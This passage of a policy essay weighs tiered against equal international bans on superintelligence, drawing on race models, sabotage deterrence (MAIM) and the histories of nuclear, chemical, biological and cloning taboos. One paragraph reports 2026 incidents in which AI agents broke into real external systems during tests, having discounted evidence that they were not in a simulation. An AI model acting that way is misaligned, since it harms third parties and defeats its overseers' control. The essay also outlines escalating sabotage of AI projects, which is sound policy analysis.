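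This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for teams with full information, and it describes the safest outcome the rivalry allows. If a reckless follower cut its safety to 0.1 anyway, the leader would have to lower its own to 0.3 to stay ahead.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on both the lead and the hostility:

| Leader's advantage | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
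| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

### What happens when a treaty removes the followers

The only measure of capability in the formula is the gap between the top two teams. Suppose ten states have a hostility of 0.5, and the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second 0.7, the third 0.5 and the other seven less than that. The risk is 60%. A tiered treaty that stops the bottom eight leaves the gap at 0.2 and the risk at 60%. A treaty that stopped only the second state would widen the gap to 0.4 and reduce the risk to 20%, but the second state would be the least likely to accept it.

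A tiered treaty would not necessarily make a race safer by reducing the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams raise the average danger when everyone's capabilities are known. This is because their model assigns capabilities at random, and the best two teams are likely to be closer together when there are more teams. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and hostility is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 91% with ten. A treaty that picked two of the ten at random would reduce the average risk to 67%, but one that kept the best two would leave it at 91%, because those two would be exactly as close as before.

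The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. A leader then has to guess how close its rivals are, and the more rivals it has, the more likely one of them is close. A team with capability *x* among *n* teams chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With hostility *e* at 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 would choose safety of 0.6 against one rival but only about 0.16 against nine, so closing the lower tier would make this team much safer.

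How far this applies to AI depends on whether the leaders fear a surprise from the lower tier. The United States has little reason to suspect that Kenya is secretly about to overtake it, and it has rough estimates of how far behind China is. The extra safety would come mainly from ruling out hidden projects in a few rich countries. The private-information case also has an exception. When capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

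Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make the race more dangerous. They found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Inspections that showed the United States and China they were nearly level could therefore make both less careful, unless the same inspections also enforced a limit.

### Where the model is too simple

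The model treats each country as one team, but the closest rival to a leading American company is probably another American company. A treaty between states would not change the gap between those two companies, although the US government could regulate both. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out uncertainty about safety, varying levels of hostility between teams, and changes over time.

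The race to superintelligence may not be a single contest in which the winner takes everything. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, a country would lose much less by finishing slightly later, and it would have less reason to cut corners. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that what counts over the long run is the benefit from AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse, so countries that manage risk well could come out ahead. This argument is more convincing for accidents a country can recover from than for losing control of a superintelligence.

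The model also assumes that every team is trying to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that American companies and officials have done most to promote the idea of a race. But they warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe there is a race. A treaty that described the United States and China as the only countries fit to build superintelligence could encourage that belief.

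The model may be too optimistic in assuming that the leader spends its whole advantage on safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped for something similar in 2024, when he proposed that Washington build up a lead and "cash in" part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals people intended. A government that ignored this risk would use a larger lead to win by a wider margin.

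### Could the threat of sabotage hold them back?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading states already restrain each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side expected to be destroyed if it attacked. If one state tried to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected sabotage would not start.

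The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would start by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt their training runs or make their chips fail more often. If this did not work, it could openly attack data centres and power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep this threat credible without letting it start a war. States would tell each other what they would attack and when, and build data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to protect their largest AI projects in ways that made sabotage impossible. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable to retaliation.

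Critics doubt that states could recognise when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose one clear trigger, a large number of AIs designing their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that a company could approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Rivals would also need inspections to see what was happening, but under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a state to admit inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably.

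Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months or years between the trigger and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a rival can stay well away from that threshold by leaving the American power grid alone, whereas an AI company has to keep moving towards the trigger to remain competitive.

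Another objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept building. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that trying to judge the right moment to strike could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

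Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison weakens their case. Perry World House reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away the programme have not succeeded so far. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas both states that MAIM is supposed to restrain have them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.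 These figures are one researcher's guesses, but raising each to 80% would give only about 51%.

MAIM would also fit awkwardly into a tiered treaty. If the treaty recognised China's right to train frontier models, an American attack on a Chinese data centre for training them would look like a breach. Russia would be another problem. As a non-frontier state, it would probably be in the lower tier, but it has nuclear weapons and strong intelligence services. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has no other way to compete.

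Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their data centres and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. These measures would reduce the danger of war, but they would also remove one reason not to race.

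*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that sabotage threats could give safety research more time, but that better chips and algorithms would probably make the threats ineffective eventually. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either. They hope states will use it to develop inspections, which would make MAIM a possible route to an agreement on limits. MIRI wants the trigger to come much earlier, when advanced chips are produced or concentrated in data centres. A state that threatened to act at that point would in effect enforce a cap on its rival.

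### What a cap between the two would do

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why both sides might want a cap. If both teams in the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, agreed to a minimum safety level of 0.9, the leader would still win, and its expected value would rise from 0.4 to 0.9. The follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.45, although it would still lose the race.

The follower would also have a strong reason to cheat. By secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7, it could win and get almost 0.7, so even a cap that benefits both would need inspectors. If hostility were 1, the leader's success would be worth nothing to the follower, which would gain nothing from the agreement. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a cap easier to negotiate as well as fairer.

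Joint safety research would be a more modest step. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because whoever finished first would be more likely to know how to build a safe system. If research halved the speed a team lost by taking precautions, the leader in the example could double its safety to 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. But this works only if the leader uses the research.

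Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on AI development itself. They question whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 has not yet produced a cap for either side.

If the cap allowed both countries to reach superintelligence more slowly, the treaty would still be tiered, though the extra time might make it safer. If the cap stopped both of them short of superintelligence, the treaty would be an equal ban on superintelligence with stricter limits for everyone else. Only the second kind of cap would fully solve the problem of racing at the top, and it would make the treaty's most important rule the same for every country.

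### Are two racers easier to bargain with than ten?

Supporters of a tiered treaty can reply that it would at least make a later cap easier to negotiate by limiting the number of states involved, since ten states have 45 bilateral relationships to manage and two have only one. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I only four years after the NPT opened for signature, and a negotiation among ten nuclear powers would probably have taken much longer.

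The race model supports this reply more than the earlier example suggests. While the top two states are racing at a safety level of 0.4, the third, with a capability of 0.5, cannot overtake them even by abandoning all precautions. But if the top two agree on complete safety, the third could win with a safety level of just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to it, compared with 0.5 if it waited for the leader to succeed, so it would join the race, and the agreement at the top might collapse. Closing the lower tier has no effect while the leaders are racing, but once they slow down it could protect a deal between them, and an equal ban would provide the same protection.

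Two privileged states may still fail to agree, however. The superpowers had the upper tier largely to themselves in 1968, yet the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for almost two decades. The number of privileged states could also rise. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three major nuclear powers, and an AI treaty that let new states into the upper tier could face the same difficulty. A treaty that kept them out would have to deal with capable states that had made no commitments or wanted to leave.

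The main weakness is the order of the two agreements. Once other countries had accepted their own limits, the United States and China would have much of what they wanted and face less pressure to limit themselves. Drafters could reduce this problem by making the lower tier's obligations lapse unless the two leaders accepted a verified cap within a fixed period, such as a year. Non-frontier states would then keep the leverage that the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995. But if the leaders missed the deadline, more countries would be free to join the race, so letting the obligations lapse would harm everyone.

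## Could stigma hold an equal ban in place?

Inspectors could count chips, but they would miss some cheating, and no court could force the United States or China to obey. Stigma might also help sustain an equal ban. Stigma is public condemnation that makes a technology damaging to a state's reputation. Over decades, it can become a taboo, so that governments hardly consider the forbidden act.

Campaigners deliberately applied this theory to nuclear weapons. The leaders of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) knew the academic literature on how weapons become stigmatised, according to E-International Relations. They argued that the TPNW, the equal ban on nuclear weapons, would work through norms, without surveillance or force.

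### How condemnation could turn into habit

A rule without exceptions lets people condemn an act whoever commits it, so a government that breaks the rule can't defend itself by pointing to a state that is allowed to do the same thing. Drawing on sociological research, *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) describes how others then label the offender, associate the label with bad qualities, treat the offender as an outsider and take away its status. If stigma keeps violations rare for long enough, armies stop training for them, ministries stop planning them, and restraint becomes a habit.

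Until that happens, stigma works as a penalty that governments weigh against the gain from cheating. Suppose that secretly breaking a ban is worth 10 to a government, and that it would lose 40 in trade and reputation if exposed. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 10/40, or 25%. If other states lawfully do the same thing, condemnation may be milder and the loss may be only 15. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below about 67%. Stigma therefore makes inspections more effective, but it does little to deter cheating that is unlikely to be discovered.

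Exempting some countries weakens the first step, because people can no longer condemn the act itself, only non-exempt countries for doing it. A 2017 analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment found the nuclear ban process legitimate because it focused on the weapons and not on a particular category of states. It noted that states that first resisted ending the slave trade and colonialism eventually accepted the new rules.

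The NPT fits the theory fairly well. Sauer and Reveraert find that it helped stigmatise North Korea but not the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which regard their arsenals as a source of prestige. As mayor of London, Boris Johnson warned that without its nuclear missiles Britain would become "a kind of military capon". A tiered AI treaty might likewise stigmatise a secret project in Brazil while making one in California respectable. It could still restrain Brazil, as the NPT restrains most of its members, but it would put no moral pressure on the states closest to superintelligence.

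Stigma also requires power. The sociologists whom Sauer and Reveraert cite found that people can impose a stigma only if they have enough influence to make the label matter. A government with nuclear weapons may not mind being excluded by 75 states without them, particularly if its own citizens admire the arsenal those states condemn.

### How the nuclear taboo formed

The history of nuclear non-use provides the best evidence that weaker states and ordinary people can stigmatise a powerful weapon. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

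That belief hardly existed at first. Shortly after the Second World War, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the 1950s senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary battlefield equipment, and Eisenhower's administration tried to make them so.

Tannenwald identifies four processes that worked against this:

- Protest movements and non-nuclear states put pressure on governments. In 1950, 500 million people signed a petition to ban the bomb, which a communist-led peace organisation had started.
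- The Soviet Union condemned nuclear weapons partly because the United States depended on them more.
- Individual leaders held back. President Truman kept the bombs out of military custody and ordered a halt to atomic bombing after Nagasaki, because he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.
- Each year without nuclear use made the next use seem a greater break with custom.

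A UN commission helped stigmatize nuclear weapons in 1948 by defining "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category. By 1994, American approval of the 1945 atomic bombings had fallen to slightly more than half.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objects that prudence explains the non-use of nuclear weapons better than morality does. Leaders may have feared retaliation or a dangerous precedent. Tannenwald replies that the United States held back in its first wars after 1945, when there was little danger of retaliation, and that officials described feeling bound by a taboo. Both motives may have mattered, and the record doesn't show how much each one did.

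Even if Tannenwald is right, the nuclear taboo covers using nuclear weapons but not possessing them. The rule against use applied to every state, and it became a taboo even though nuclear powers openly prepared to break it. The rule against possession exempted five states, and in those states possession never became shameful. This fits the theory, but it is bad news for a ban on superintelligence. A superintelligence could do harm without anybody deciding to use it, so the ban would need a taboo on building one.

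### Gas, from 1899 to Ukraine

Chemical weapons have such a taboo, and it started almost by accident. Price and Tannenwald recount in *Norms and Deterrence* that the Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anybody had developed one. Delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban was unimportant. Germany used chlorine in the First World War anyway, at first releasing it from cylinders, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart.

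After the war, the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the danger of gas to win protective tariffs, and army gas departments did the same to save their budgets. This frightened the public so much that governments returned to prohibition. In 1922 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban at a naval conference in Washington, against the advice of the experts, who wanted gas treated like any other weapon. That treaty never took effect, but it provided the wording for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Diplomats accepted each new ban partly because it seemed only to repeat an old one.

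The prohibition on gas held surprisingly well in the Second World War. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. Historians also attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation elsewhere and to armies that were unprepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma helped keep armies unprepared by preventing gas from becoming standard equipment.

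The early ban on gas had a harmful exemption. The 1899 declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, which in practice meant wars among states that considered themselves civilised. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936 and defended itself by saying Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted among those states. In 1988, when Iraq was using gas against Iran, Iraq's foreign minister told Europeans that they lived on "a civilized continent" and saw the matter differently.

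The 1993 CWC removed such exceptions and added inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, and international inspectors had verified the destruction. No other treaty has eliminated so many weapons of mass destruction. Stigma explains only part of this, because the main possessors no longer valued these weapons much.

Syria tested the taboo more severely. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and possibly more than 1,400. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had strengthened the norm, because governments condemned it, both sides in the war denied responsibility, and Syria joined the CWC. But the Syrian government kept some of its chemical weapons. International investigators later attributed at least nine chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018 to its forces, including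 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people.

E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that commentators also thought the norm had survived in 2013, even though there were no military strikes of the kind Western leaders had discussed, no agreed process for assigning blame and little prospect of prosecutions. A norm that would survive any violation may not be restraining anyone. A government's denial is evidence that it expects punishment if others learn the truth, but that expectation did not protect the people of Khan Shaykhun.

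Violations have continued since. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. That year OPCW laboratories also found tear gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from the front. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Other members did lower the standing of both Syria and Russia, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 and refusing to re-elect Russia to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. Neither penalty was severe, but a tiered treaty that exempted Russia would have given members no grounds for either.

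### The Soviet programme behind a universal ban

The Biological Weapons Convention relied on stigma much more heavily, because it had no inspectors. Hardly any government would have defended germ warfare in public, but from about 1973 the Soviet Union expanded its weapons work behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

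In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme carried on. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant on the same day.

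The Soviet government responded to stigma by hiding its biological weapons programme rather than ending it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same. A universal rule loses much of its moral force if each side believes the other is only pretending to obey, and only inspections could have corrected that belief. Governments began negotiating an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has none.

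A superintelligence project would be harder to hide than an anthrax fermenter, at least while it needed tens of thousands of chips. But the reward for hiding it would also be far greater. In the earlier calculation, if a government gained 100 from cheating and lost 40 from exposure, it would cheat even if it were certain to be exposed. It might also expect to escape that loss, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could be powerful enough to ignore everyone's disapproval. Any restraint would have to come while the project was still under way.

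### What has the nuclear ban changed?

The TPNW is the most deliberate attempt to stigmatise a weapon that powerful states still value. None of those states has joined yet, nor has any NATO member, though the Philippines, a US treaty ally, has. In a 2022 statement, presidents Biden and Macron said the treaty did not reflect the security environment and was at odds with the existing disarmament system (cited in Williams 2026, *On Theories of Change*).

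The nuclear powers have at least thought the treaty worth opposing. In October 2020, when it was close to the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, the Associated Press obtained a letter in which the United States told countries that had joined that they had made a strategic error and should withdraw. This suggests that the United States expected the treaty to do some harm.

The allies have moved towards the treaty and then away from it. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands observed the parties' first meeting in 2022, but no NATO member attended the third in 2025. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Hiroshima survivor Setsuko Thurlow criticised Japan for staying away from the first review conference in 2026. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made many allied governments value American protection more.

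Investors responded somewhat more. In 2018 the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and at the international level. In their 2025 report, ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX counted 260 financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies, down from 287 two years earlier. But the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. The world spent $118.8 billion on nuclear arsenals in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to the ICAN figures that Karim cites.

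The review conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. It also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the declaration condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and expresses alarm that states are relying on it more. The parties agree much more easily than NPT members do, partly because the states they want to change did not attend.

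World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* makes a more favourable case, although it acknowledges that nuclear-armed states avoid the treaty's meetings. The treaty has been in force for only five years. The taboo against gas weapons took most of a century to produce disarmament, and supporters of an AI ban cannot count on having that long.

Stigma also puts more pressure on democracies than on authoritarian states. Williams calls the TPNW's focus on democracies tone-deaf when authoritarian governments are working together. Campaigners can organise against an arms company in Rotterdam but not against a missile factory in Russia. They could likewise shame an American AI company through its customers and the press, whereas a Chinese company would face much less public pressure at home. Washington would probably object to a ban that depended on such uneven pressure.

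### What survey experiments found about the taboo

If the nuclear taboo were as strong as the name suggests, most people would reject nuclear use without asking what it would achieve. *Atomic Aversion* (Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, 2013) tested this by telling Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory and asking them to choose between a conventional strike and a nuclear one. Both would kill the same number of Syrian civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, but the researchers randomly varied the conventional strike's chance.

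When the two strikes were equally likely to succeed, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. Nearly 40% preferred it when the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success, and just over half did when that chance was 45%. Respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many would abandon it for a military advantage.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) made the moral objection to bombing much stronger in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either continue a ground invasion, losing another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb a city to force a surrender.

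| Alternative to the ground invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |

The 11-point gap between the two strikes that killed 100,000 people roughly measures the extra aversion to nuclear weapons. About 59% of respondents would have approved of each version of the nuclear strike if the president had ordered it.

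These answers concern imagined crises, and presidents decide on nuclear use without consulting the public. Leaders may feel the taboo more strongly than the public does because they would bear the responsibility. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* notes that a decade of this research stalled over disputes about method. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that the public would stop a government from using nuclear weapons in an emergency.

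In a third study, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons surveyed 1,219 Americans about the TPNW. Roughly 65% of those who saw no criticism of the treaty supported it. Support was lower among those who saw objections like the American government's, such as that the treaty ignored security threats, or who were told that people like themselves opposed it. The same researchers surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, and about 75% favoured joining. The Japanese government has not joined, so even a large majority may have little effect if voters care more about other things.

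The taboo on using nuclear weapons may itself be weakening. Tannenwald's *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today* (2018) examined the threat that Trump's first administration posed to it, and CISAC's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* states its judgement in its title. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but Williams quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying that people now discuss small nuclear weapons as if their use could be contained or permissible.

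### Could people come to abhor superintelligence?

A poll the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025 suggests the public would be receptive. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, but in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, 63% also said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

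The two questions were worded differently, so the results can't establish a trend, but they show no sign that revulsion is growing rapidly. The 2025 answer also combined people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superintelligence, and only the second group has anything like a taboo. Opposing a dangerous machine is easy when the question mentions no benefits. Judging by the nuclear experiments, support for a ban might fall sharply if respondents heard that superintelligence could cure cancer, or that China was about to build it.

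The expected benefits of superintelligence are probably the greatest obstacle to stigmatizing it. Sarin has no use that voters would miss, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. A campaign against superintelligence would have to persuade them that the next, more helpful version of a familiar product was abhorrent. Political and business leaders are also making the word "superintelligence" attractive. Trump has called all AI "super intelligence", and Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Eisenhower's officials failed to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary, but the public had already seen photographs of Hiroshima.

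Superintelligence has no victims whose photographs could help build a stigma against it. If its critics are right about the risk of extinction, humanity also would not survive the first disaster of the worst kind. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo could outlast a single violation if governments responded firmly, and the taboo on chemical weapons has outlasted dozens, but a ban on superintelligence might have to prevent every violation.

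The incidents of 2026 partly fill this gap, because they gave the public identifiable wrongdoing by real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had recklessly discounted evidence to the contrary. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". But the damage was small, and a company can answer such criticism by promising better tests. People who are angry about careless containment may not conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

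Campaigners would also struggle to say exactly what the public should condemn. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" because any nuclear explosion crosses it, however small the weapon. AI has no such natural line, because it becomes more capable gradually. Negotiators could set a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) for training, and inspectors could enforce it, but few people will ever be horrified that a training run exceeded it. Campaigners might do better to focus on a more vivid prohibition, such as a ban on AI systems that design their successors without human control, and leave the compute limit to the treaty's technical rules.

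### The case of human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent, because people condemned it before anybody had done it. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings, and dozens of countries have since passed bans. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans called cloning humans morally wrong. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human may be technically possible, but nobody has confirmed a case yet.

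| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear use | Human cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims before the first rule | None in 1899 | Many, in 1945 | None | None |
| Gain from breaking the rule | Modest for most armies | Large in some wars | Small | Enormous, if the owner could control it |
| Boundary | Clear for nerve gas, blurred for tear gas | An explosion | A birth | Gradual |
| Could the rule survive a violation? | It has, repeatedly | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps not |

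Governments sometimes forbid a technology before it has killed anyone, as the gas ban of 1899 and the cloning bans of the 1990s show. Cloning was easier to give up, however, because no country feared that a rival with clones would dominate it, almost nobody lost a useful product, and it was easy to see what the bans covered.

The failed attempt at a cloning treaty also shows the risk of making a ban too broad. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and nearly every government opposed the practice. But the United States and others insisted on also banning cloned embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The negotiators gave up on a treaty, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Campaigners who tried to stigmatise all advanced AI along with superintelligence might lose agreement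 on both.

### Where disapproval would have most effect

Stigma would probably help most inside the companies. A frontier developer needs investors, customers, and researchers who could easily find other work. If superintelligence were as disreputable as germ warfare, many of these people would refuse to take part, and some would report colleagues who did, much as Pasechnik defected and revealed parts of the Soviet germ weapons program that satellites had not.

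Technology workers have used this power before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025, when military work had become more respectable in Silicon Valley. Company norms can change within a few years if no law supports them.

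An equal ban would give such norms legal support, and a tiered treaty would remove much of that support in the frontier states. Under an equal ban, an engineer in California who objected to building superintelligence could say that the project was illegal everywhere. Under a tiered treaty, the employer could reply that the world had agreed to let the United States build it.

That advantage would begin only once the frontier states had accepted the ban, and the TPNW's record suggests that outsiders' disapproval alone would not make them accept it. After that, habits would still take years to form, and automation could reduce the number of people whose refusal mattered. Until those habits formed, compliance would depend mainly on inspectors, backed by penalties large enough that a government would obey even if it felt no shame.
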